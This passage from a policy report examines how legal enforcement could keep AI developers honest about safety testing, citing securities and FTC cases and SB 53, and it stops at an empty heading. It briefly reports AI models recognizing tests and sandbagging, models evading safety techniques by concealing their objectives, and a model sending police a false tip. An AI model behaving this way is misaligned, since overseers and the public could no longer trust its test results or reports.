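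An outsider who ran the same model on the same tasks could still get a different result, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In the experiments described in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict on all three runs. Scores averaged over many tasks were much steadier, so a rerun can expose a large falsehood but not a small one. If a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 100 tasks and an outsider gets 18, chance could easily explain the difference. A score of 30 would be very hard to explain by chance if the outsider used the same settings.

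The test settings are a separate problem. Suppose the outsider gets 60% by giving the model better tools. This shows that the model is more capable than readers of the system card would have thought, but not that the developer misreported its test. The developer can say that both numbers are correct, and the outsider can't check that claim unless the developer described its elicitation in detail.

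Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested. A model that behaves more cautiously in a test than in ordinary use, or deliberately does worse, will give a misleading result to everyone who runs the same test. A rerun that produced the same score would then confirm that the developer reported it honestly, but the score would still be misleading.

### Proof from inside the company

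If nobody can repeat a test, the case against a developer depends on records of the original test. Harkonen's conviction rested on evidence of this kind. The jury saw the clinical trial's plan and the series of analyses, and heard from the statistician who ran them. According to the appeals court, nearly everybody involved in the clinical trial testified that the press release misrepresented its results. Harkonen's efforts to keep experts from seeing the draft release also counted against him, because they suggested he knew what the experts would object to.

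In a case about a system card, the most useful records would be:

- logs of every run, with the date, the model version, the settings and the number of tries, which would show whether the developer reported an unusually low score
- the model's answers and the grades they received, which would let an expert regrade them without running the model again
- successive drafts of the system card, which would show whether someone removed a warning or changed "did not" to "cannot"
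- messages between the testers and the people who wrote the card, which could show who knew about a problem and when
- the saved model itself, with the version of the safeguards used in the test, which would let a court-appointed expert repeat the work

Some of these records would also protect an honest developer. If a company reported 12% and an outsider later got 60%, the company could use complete logs to show that it had made a serious effort and that the outsider's technique did not exist at the time.

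SB 53 requires developers to keep very little of this. In the text published by AGORA, the only rule about keeping test information is that developers must keep for five years whatever they redact. The section does not require them to keep logs, answers, drafts, messages or old versions of a model. It also doesn't specify when the five years begin, though the date of publication would be the natural choice.

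This rule applies only to text that a developer redacts from a published document. A developer that writes a paragraph about a worrying virus-design test and then blacks it out must keep the paragraph, but the rule does not require it to keep anything if it left the test out from the start.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was available. A safety protocol records what the company planned to do, and that kind of document helped to convict Harkonen.

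SB 53 does create one set of dated records outside the company. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a developer told the state in March that a model might evade its control and told the public in April that there was no such risk, the attorney general could compare the two statements. But the developer also writes these summaries, and they cover only risks from internal use.

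Apart from SB 53, American courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit. But a company that automatically deletes messages after 90 days could lose the most revealing ones long before anyone questioned its system card. Employees could still describe the tests, but a tester might not remember two years later whether a score came from the third run or the fifth.

If the state bears the burden of proof, a developer that keeps few records could be harder to punish than one that keeps careful logs. A substantiation rule like the one in consumer-protection law would reduce that advantage, because the state could win without proving the claim false.

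## What does securities enforcement show about false safety claims?

American regulators and investors have used securities law against companies that misrepresented the safety of dams, aircraft and software. These cases are the closest thing to a test of whether punishment can keep companies honest about safety. They also matter directly to frontier developers, because Anthropic and SpaceX, xAI's owner, first sold shares to the public in 2026.

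Two parts of securities law matter most here. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, forbids false statements and half-truths in connection with buying or selling any security, including shares in a private company. The SEC can seek fines, repayment of profits and court orders. Investors can sue too, but only if they bought or sold the security, relied on the statement and lost money because of it, and they must prove scienter (generally, intent to deceive or recklessness). Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only the registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. If that document was materially false when it took effect, people who bought the shares can recover losses from the company even if the error was innocent. They can also sue over some pure omissions, where the company left out a fact that SEC rules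 required it to include.

### Dams and airplanes

Vale, a Brazilian company and one of the world's largest iron ore producers, kept mining waste behind a dam at Brumadinho. According to the law blog Cooley PubCo, Vale told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" in evaluating its dams and that all of them had certificates of stability. In SEC filings between October 2016 and December 2018, it also claimed that it had found no anomalies in the dams, according to Compliance Week's *SEC accuses Vale of safety audit manipulation in 2019 dam collapse*. The Brumadinho dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people.

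In April 2022, the SEC sued Vale, alleging that the Brazilian mining company had manipulated dam safety audits since 2016 and obtained fraudulent stability certificates (SEC, 2022). The complaint accused Vale of deceiving investors knowingly or recklessly, and investors had filed their own suits years earlier, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Charges Vale with Securities Law Violations after Brumadinho Dam Collapse* (2022). Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2023), about 1.4% of the more than $4 billion in market value it lost after the collapse.

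Some of the misleading claims appeared in Vale's sustainability reports, which, like system cards, are written by companies for a wide audience. The case also complicates the argument for independent checks. Vale had outside certificates to show investors, but the SEC alleged that Vale had tampered with the audits behind them. If so, the certificates made the false claims more convincing.

Boeing's misleading statements began after the first 737 MAX crash. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed after a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the plane's nose down. The next month, Boeing's internal safety board considered how much work a crew would face, and how little time they would have, if MCAS kept activating, according to Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022). The board concluded that the software posed a safety issue that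 Boeing had to fix. Later that month, Boeing said in a press release that the 737 MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown.

A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. In April, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that there had been no gaps in the plane's certification, although he had seen information to the contrary. In September 2022, the SEC announced charges, and Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million (SEC 2022). The second crash came four months after the press release, and the fine came nearly four years after the release. Boeing's $200 million fine was less than its average daily revenue in 2018, when it took in about $101 billion.

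The SEC's order against Boeing, quoted in NYU Law's *The Boeing Company*, rests on the company's "failure to exercise reasonable care" in what it told the public, so the SEC did not have to show that Boeing meant to deceive anyone. That is close to the standard in SB 53, whose good-faith exception protects only reasonable statements. The case also shows that a regulator can make an executive pay personally, which California's fine does not do.

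Neither company went to trial, and in both cases a disaster exposed the problem. Investigators could trace each disaster to its cause, and then to internal records that contradicted the company's assurances. They would have no such starting point for a false claim about a model's knowledge of weapons.

### A security statement on a website

The SEC's suit against SolarWinds, which makes network management software, is the case that most resembles a dispute over a system card. In December 2020 the company disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, and its share price fell about 25% in two days. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian intelligence.

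For years, SolarWinds had a "Security Statement" on its website that said it used strong passwords and tightly controlled access to its systems. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The complaint relied on internal documents, including a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called the company's remote access setup "not very secure".

In July 2024 the judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case. Mondaq's *SEC dismisses cyber disclosure case against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that he treated the company's other statements from before the attack as puffery and found nothing misleading in its first announcements of the attack. But he allowed the claim about the Security Statement to proceed, and held that the SEC had alleged enough facts to suggest scienter. SolarWinds had written the statement mainly for customers, but investors could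 read it too, and its descriptions of passwords and access were specific enough to compare with the company's records.

A system card that describes a developer's safeguards in similar detail could support the same kind of claim. But the ruling only allowed the SEC's case to continue. A judge at that stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true, and SolarWinds never had to answer the evidence at a trial.

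The SEC and SolarWinds told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle in principle. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that they never finalized the settlement and that the SEC dropped the case in November without any payment. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion", and the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. The Harvard article reads the dismissal as a sign that the agency is narrowing its enforcement. The agency's leadership had changed after the 2024 election.

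Investors who sued SolarWinds separately in Texas did better than the regulator, settling for $26 million in 2022. Private suits can therefore make up for a regulator that drops a case, at least where a share price has fallen sharply. Under SB 53, however, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so nobody else could pursue it if a new attorney general dropped a case.

### Exxon's two estimates

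New York's attorney general sued Exxon Mobil in October 2018 over what the company had told investors about the cost of future climate regulation. PBS's *Exxon Mobil wins lawsuit over climate change risks* describes two estimates that Exxon used. A "proxy cost" predicted how regulation worldwide might reduce demand for oil and gas, and a "greenhouse gas cost" estimated how local rules might affect a particular project. The state argued that Exxon had applied much lower costs to some projects than investors would have expected, or no costs at all, making them look more profitable. Exxon replied that it had used each estimate where it was appropriate.

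In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, Ostrager (2019) ruled for the company after a 12-day trial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon wins climate change lawsuit* (2019), the judge observed that no investor had testified to being misled and that Exxon had disclosed its use of both measures by 2014. On the last day of the trial, the state had dropped the two claims that required proof of a scheme to mislead or of investors' reliance. That left only the question of whether Exxon had broken New York's Martin Act and a related statute, neither of which requires proof of intent.

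New York had most of the advantages California's attorney general could hope for under SB 53. It had subpoenaed internal documents over several years and did not need to prove intent to deceive. It still lost because it could not show that two internal estimates, made for different purposes, amounted to a false statement.

An AI developer could easily be in Exxon's position. Suppose it publishes a one-try score of 12% in its system card but plans its own security around a ten-try score of 60%. An attorney general might accuse it of giving the public one number while using another internally. If the card explained that the company uses both measures and what each is for, the developer could give the same answer as Exxon. That answer would be much weaker if the card never mentioned the ten-try measure. One New York trial judge's decision does not bind any court in California, but it shows how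 hard it can be to prove deception from an internal estimate.

### Companies that claimed to have AI

The SEC has had less trouble with companies that exaggerated their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had advertised that its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments, but it had never built an algorithm to do that. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system, but imposed no fine. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, though most orders needed human help.

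Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of fraud. He had raised more than $42 million, telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to prosecutors, the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and workers overseas completed them by hand.

Each of these claims was easy to test. An investigator could ask to see Delphia's algorithm, or count the orders that a person had handled at Presto. Neither check required deciding how many tries a model should get or which tools it should have. The cases therefore offer little evidence of how a regulator would handle a disputed test of a model's ability to design viruses. They suggest that a developer could be penalized for claiming to have run a test that never took place, or for describing a safeguard as in place before installing it.

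In Delphia's case, an inspection exposed the falsehood. Registered investment advisers must let SEC examiners look at their records, and Delphia admitted to examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data in this way. The prospect of a penalty still did not deter the company, which kept making similar claims until 2023.

### Which developers does the law reach?

The main American frontier developers are at different stages of becoming public companies.

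| Developer | Position in late 2026 | Main exposure under securities law |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | Public for many years (Google through its parent, Alphabet) | Rule 10b-5, for statements that reach investors |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | SpaceX listed in June and raised $75 billion | Rule 10b-5, and section 11 for the registration statement |
| Anthropic | Listed in November, with an offering worth $81.3 billion | Rule 10b-5, and section 11 for the registration statement |
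| OpenAI | Private; at an early stage of preparing to list in September | Rule 10b-5, in suits by private investors or the SEC |

The two sums come from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and OpenAI's position comes from Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Nate was also a private company, so staying private does not protect a developer from a fraud case, though it does reduce what the developer has to disclose. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) points out that frontier developers funded their growth almost entirely with private money, and so avoided the public disclosures that come with registering shares.

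Section 11 could cost a developer far more than any state AI law. Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each in an offering registered effective November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose a hypothetical developer sold the same number of shares at the same price, and its registration statement contained a materially false claim about safety testing. If the price was $60 when buyers sued, they could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total. The developer would not owe damages for any part of the fall that it proved had other causes. If that part was $8 a share, $14.7 billion would remain, which is 49 times the $300 million loss needed to deter the $100 million lie in the earlier example.

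Section 11 is usually weaker than that example suggests. Buyers can recover only the amount by which the price has fallen below the offering price. If the shares had risen to $120 and then fallen to $90 when the lie was exposed, buyers would recover nothing under section 11 and would have to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5. Buyers must also show that their particular shares came from the offering, which becomes difficult once employees start selling other shares on the same exchange. Finally, section 11 covers only what the registration statement contained on the day it took effect, so it normally wouldn't cover a system card published a year later.

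Rule 10b-5 could cover that card. The SEC's cases against Vale, Boeing and SolarWinds relied on sustainability reports, a press release and a web page, so a safety statement need not appear in a financial filing. The statement must be specific, though. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that, in the months before its offering, Anthropic answered a departing researcher's criticism by saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A court might well call that puffery, because no reader could tell how many competitors would need stronger safeguards for the claim to be false.

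### What the developers told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, has an unusually long risk factors section, the part of a filing that lists what could go wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. It fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's took up 38 pages.

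Several of the warnings concern safety testing itself. Ortutay quotes one that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", partly because Anthropic's models now contribute to its research. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Misaligned behavior could also undermine the safety research that the models help carry out. Anthropic adds in the filing that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

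These admissions are useful because a reader of a system card would want to know that the company doubts how long its measurements will stay reliable. But a warning that something "may" happen gives no test, date or score, so it is almost impossible to prove false. Companies also list risks partly to shield themselves from later lawsuits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*.

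Readers have disagreed about how candid the filing is. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business, and had understated how much it would pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing says little about the risks to people other than investors, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus.

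Courts limit how far a warning can protect a company. Facebook told investors in its 2016 annual report that misuse of user data could harm its business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue, because a company can mislead people by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but then dismissed the appeal without deciding it.

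An AI developer's warning that its tests "may" become less reliable could likewise be a half-truth if its researchers had already found that this was happening. Nobody appears to have accused Anthropic of that. Investors would also struggle to claim that a company had hidden an event that had already been in the news. For example, two weeks before Anthropic filed, ABC News reported that one of the company's models had sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia.

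SpaceX warned in a filing that it could lose access to some markets because of official inquiries into sexually abusive images made with xAI's Grok model, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). This is a different kind of safety disclosure because it concerned the commercial effects of a failure that was already public. xAI's January statement that it had added measures to block requests for such images would be easier to check, since anyone with an account could test them.

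No investor appears to have sued Anthropic or SpaceX over what it said about safety testing, though Anthropic had been public for barely two weeks by early December. The closest thing to a complaint about SpaceX was a letter to the SEC from SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, four days after the company listed. *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the group objected because the filing did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders, a matter of staffing rather than safety testing.

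Tesla shareholders have filed a proposed class action in Texas alleging that the company hid significant risks in the cars it used for its robotaxi service in Austin, according to Teslarati's *Tesla ‘activist shareholders’ sue company and Elon Musk for Robotaxi rollout*. Anyone could watch those cars on public roads, which isn't true of an AI developer's internal tests.

Outsiders who want to challenge frontier developers have turned to laws other than securities law. In November, four groups sued five developers under California's unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

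### When the victims are not investors

Securities law protects people who buy and sell securities. If an AI agent emptied someone's bank account, that person could not sue under Rule 10b-5, even if the system card was false. When investors win a suit, the company pays them, so its current shareholders bear the cost, and other victims of the lie receive nothing.

Securities law also measures harm by its effect on the share price, which can leave out most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion conceals a 1% chance that its model will contribute to a disaster costing the world $5 trillion. The expected damage to the world is $50 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of the company, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 1% of the share price. Technology shares often move that much in a day for no clear reason, so investors would struggle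 to prove that exposing the lie caused the fall. If the disaster happened, the price would collapse and investors would have a much stronger claim, but the company might have too little money left to pay them.

Securities law could deter a lie better if exposing it would quickly cost the company sales. For example, a false safety statement might have allowed a developer to release a model that it should have held back under its own framework. Exposure could then force the company to withdraw the model, and investors would immediately see the lost revenue.

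### The auditors behind the record

American law punishes companies for false accounts, but it also requires yearly outside audits, and since the Enron scandal a federally supervised board has inspected the auditors. The estimate by Dyck and colleagues that about one fraud in three comes to light, and the large losses of reputation that Karpoff and colleagues found, both come from this system of audits and penalties. Neither study can show how honest company accounts would be if nobody outside had to check them.

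The cases about safety claims do not isolate the effect of penalties either, because several of the companies also faced outside checks other than financial audits. Vale had outside safety certificates, though they were corrupt, and the Federal Aviation Administration had to approve the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it. SEC examiners had inspected Delphia. SolarWinds' Security Statement is the closest match to an unchecked system card, because no law required an outsider to confirm it. The company's security weaknesses led to legal action only after foreign spies had broken into its systems, and the SEC recovered nothing.

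Securities law required an independent accountant to audit the annual accounts in Anthropic's registration statement before the company could sell shares, but it did not require anyone outside the company to check what Anthropic told investors about its safety tests.

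## What does consumer-protection enforcement show?

Consumer-protection law covers what companies tell their customers, and it usually applies whether or not a company meant to deceive them. Its substantiation rule, which requires companies to have evidence for a claim before they make it, could be useful against a developer whose tests nobody else can repeat.

### Deception without intent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company knew the claim was false or that anyone believed it.

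State laws generally work similarly. California's Unfair Competition Law bans fraudulent business practices, and the state can usually win by showing that a practice was likely to deceive the public, without proving intent.

The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes. Accurate details in the text may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. Suppose a developer announces that its new model "cannot help anyone build a weapon", and explains in an appendix that the model had one try at each task and no tools in testing. The appendix might not be enough under the FTC's approach, although accurate disclosure usually protected the company in the court cases about drug trials.

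However, the FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know, so a developer could argue that the readers of its system card are specialists who understand what a one-try score means.

### What evidence did the company hold?

The substantiation requirement goes back to a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, Pfizer had claimed that a sunburn treatment would anesthetize nerves in the skin, and the FTC said the company needed support for such a claim before making it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, explains that making the claim without a reasonable basis would be unlawful even if the product worked. Otherwise, customers would have to buy the product to find out whether it worked, which the FTC called an "economic gamble", according to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the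 70s* (2021).

The FTC (1984) restated the rule in a second policy statement. It reasoned that a company making an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had no such basis. A company that makes a claim without a reasonable basis therefore misleads its customers about the evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true.

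If an advertisement refers to particular evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. In other cases, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by considering:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

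The FTC has asked for "competent and reliable scientific evidence" to support claims about health and safety, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011).

The company must have the evidence before it publishes the claim. Suppose a developer tests its filter on only 20 requests for weapon-making instructions, and the filter blocks them all. In January, the developer announces that the filter blocks 98% of such requests. The test result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 84%. If a proper test in March confirms the 98%, the January claim was true but still unlawful. The FTC might not sue, because it allows itself to consider later evidence when choosing cases and writing orders.

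To investigate a claim, the FTC privately asks the company for its evidence. The FTC needs the records that existed when the company made the claim, so it can still investigate if the company has since withdrawn the model. Missing records weaken the company's defense, whereas under SB 53 they could help a developer if the state has the burden of proof. The table applies the two approaches to three hypothetical claims.

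| Claim in a system card | What would show that it was false | What would show that it was unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|
| "The model solved 12% of the tasks" | Records with a different score | No adequate record of the test |
| "Our filter blocks 98% of weapons requests" | A reliable test with a lower rate | Records showing that the developer tried only 20 requests |
| "The model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon" | A demonstration that it can | Records showing one try per task and no tools, if experts would expect more |

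FTC staff carry out a kind of independent check when they examine a developer's records. But they do this only after the developer has published a safety statement, and only at companies the FTC chooses to investigate. The public rarely hears about an investigation before it ends.

### Four claims about accuracy

Texas and the FTC have challenged companies in four cases over figures or performance claims for AI products. These cases are the closest to a dispute over a system card.

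| Company and product | What it claimed | What the authorities alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records | Fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000 | The figures were "likely inaccurate" | Agreement with Texas, with no civil penalty |
| Workado, detection of AI-written text | 98.3% accuracy | 74.5% at best on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic | Order made final in August 2025: no accuracy claims without evidence |
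| IntelliVision, facial recognition | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market, with no racial or gender bias | Outside the top 100 on one measure in government tests, with different error rates across groups | Order made final in January 2025: no misrepresenting accuracy or performance across groups |
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detection of all weapons | Missed weapons, including a knife later used in a school stabbing | Court order in December 2024: no claims without evidence, and some schools could cancel contracts |

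A hallucination is false content that an AI system presents as fact. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rates. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but National Law Review notes that the agreement imposed none.

To support Pieces' claim of fewer than one severe error in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If they check n summaries and find none, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. Checking 10,000 would therefore support only a rate below about one in 3,300. A regulator could reject the claim because people had checked too few summaries, without learning the true error rate.

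Reviewers would also have to agree on which errors were severe. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces said the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations by risk. Frontier developers have the same difficulty when they decide which answers would meaningfully help someone build a weapon.

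In the FTC case *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the agency alleged that the company had taken a free AI model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it to recognize research abstracts written by ChatGPT. Workado used their test result on academic text to advertise an AI-writing detector for marketing copy and other ordinary writing, without running its own tests on such text. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model recognized only 53.2% of AI-written passages.

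A frontier developer could make a similar mistake by using tests of one version of a model to support a claim about another. The FTC could discover the mismatch from the test records. Its proposed order would have made Workado post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim (*Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2025). Readers of system cards would also find a similar description useful.

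IntelliVision claimed that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" without defining bias. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that people disagree about what the word means. Some would require equal error rates for every group, while others would look at the developers' intentions or diligence. He concluded that a company that leaves the word undefined must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation. By the same reasoning, a developer that calls its model "low risk" might need evidence for several meanings of "risk", unless it specifies one.

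Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote another *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) in the Evolv case. It describes how Evolv promoted a report on its scanners as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and remove unfavorable information from the report.

Evolv published a 25-page version of a test report on its scanners but withheld a 52-page version, according to NBC Chicago. The longer version, which was released by mistake in response to a public records request, showed that the scanners had detected only 58% of knives. After a stabbing at a school that used the scanners, officials made them more sensitive, which led to a false alarm rate of 50%, according to the FTC.

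In all three federal cases, people outside the company had produced damaging evidence. The students had published their results, and an Evolv scanner had failed in front of its users. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, had tested IntelliVision's software and posted the scores, and the FTC's complaint relied directly on this independent check. The FTC can bring a substantiation case without an outside test, but these cases suggest that outside tests make it much easier to know which companies to investigate.

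### The FTC in 2026

The FTC has become less willing to blame AI companies for what their customers might do. In 2024 it banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generates customer reviews. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review old orders that might burden AI innovation, and in December the FTC canceled the ban. The agency concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had not described a violation, because it did not allege that Rytr had itself deceived anyone or knew that its users would.

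But the FTC also wrote in the order that it would continue to hold companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their AI can do. The lawyer DiResta (2026) calls this a "dual approach" in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. If this approach continues, the FTC is unlikely to punish a developer merely because criminals might misuse its model, but it could still act if the developer misrepresented the model's abilities or safeguards.

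DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases about exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026. The thirteenth concerned CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms, which sold a service that they said used AI to listen to conversations through smart devices and choose advertisements. The FTC alleged that the companies did no listening and resold email lists instead. Investigators could determine whether the claims were true by finding out what the product did, as in the SEC's cases against Delphia and Presto. None of the enforcement cases that DiResta reviews required the FTC to judge a test of dangerous abilities.

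In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI. Under the proposal, it could be deceptive for a company to steer an AI system away from accurate answers for reasons it doesn't clearly disclose, or to misrepresent how often the system makes mistakes. The part on misrepresenting mistakes would cover claims like Pieces', while the part on steering answers is more controversial. Companies that alter their models' answers to comply with state AI laws could also risk federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

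### Does a system card count as advertising?

The FTC can regulate only commercial speech, as it acknowledged in a policy statement (FTC, 2016). To decide what is commercial, it uses factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, such as whether the text describes a particular product and whether the company had an economic motive for publishing it. A system card describes a product and usually appears when the product goes on sale. But California law now requires some of the card's contents, and many passages may interest only researchers.

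The FTC doesn't appear to have decided whether a system card is commercial speech. It could avoid the question by challenging the same claim in a launch announcement or a sales presentation, where the commercial purpose is obvious. It could do this even if the customers were companies, since seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count involved claims made to businesses.

Materiality may be a bigger obstacle. Under the 1983 statement, a claim injures customers if they would have chosen differently without the deception, so danger to other people doesn't count unless it would affect a customer's choice. A bank choosing a model to write software will care whether the model leaks the bank's data, but may not care whether it could help a stranger design a virus.

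The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is explicit, if it significantly involves safety, or if the company knew or should have known that it was false. A developer that advertises its caution would struggle to argue that customers don't care about it. The FTC could support its case with a survey, or with evidence that customers pay more for models from careful developers. Evolv's customers were schools and other venues, while the people most at risk were students and visitors. But a school is responsible for its students in a way that a bank that buys an AI model is not responsible for the possible victims of an engineered virus.

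### When experts disagree about the test

In the Evolv case, the court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires evidence from qualified people working objectively and using methods "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". Few tests of catastrophic risk would meet that standard. Crowell & Moring advises in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for AI performance claims are still developing, but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

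If the FTC applied the Evolv standard strictly, a developer could not claim that its model was unable to help a novice build a weapon until experts agreed on how to test for that. The developer could still report that the model solved 12 of 100 tasks on one try, because a complete test log would be enough to support that claim.

The six factors in the 1984 statement allow a more flexible answer. Suppose a false claim would add a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $10 billion, and a much better test would cost $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million, or 20 times the cost of the test, so the FTC could reasonably expect the developer to run it. The statement doesn't limit the consequences of a false claim to harm to customers, so the FTC could also consider harm to third parties when deciding how much evidence to demand, even if their safety alone doesn't make the claim material.

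A developer could not rely entirely on its industry's judgment either. The FTC wrote in 1984 that approval from a self-regulatory group would not automatically protect a company.

### Little money and few rulings

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court made it much harder for the FTC to collect money. For years, the agency had asked federal courts for refunds under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The Court held unanimously that this section allows only injunctions, which are orders to stop or prevent violations, as Ferguson explained in his statement on Evolv.

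To get money for a violation of section 5 alone, the FTC must now win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then file a second case in federal court. There, the Act requires the FTC to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that made an honest but unsupported claim could therefore break the law without ever having to pay.

Companies can still agree to pay. CMG Media and its partners settled for a total of $930,000. In another 2026 case, the FTC obtained an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which had allegedly made false promises about earnings. Its operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford more, according to CFO Dive. A frontier developer could pay much more, but it could also afford to fight both cases the FTC would have to win.

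Evolv paid nothing, but the order let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days. It excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had seen how well the scanners worked. A similar order could cost a frontier developer more than a fine under SB 53. If customers still owed a developer $2 billion under contracts it had won with a false safety claim, cancellations covering a tenth of that sum would cost it $200 million in revenue.

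A court might reject such an order if the developer contested it. Ferguson thought the cancellation requirement was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the complaint but opposed that part of the settlement.

All four cases about accuracy ended in settlements, so no judge decided whether the claims were false or the evidence inadequate. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC alleged that Workado's accuracy claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated", and the settlement did not establish which. A developer can therefore learn little from the settlements about how many tasks, tries or tools its testing must include before it can claim that a model is safe.

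## What have the first cases against frontier developers tested?

Regulators have punished companies for exaggerating what their AI products could do, but none of those cases concerned how a frontier developer tests for severe danger. In 2026, critics and state officials began to challenge frontier developers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. Florida and California each sued OpenAI, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other groups sued five developers at once. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether any of the disputed statements was false.

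### A safety framework with two readings

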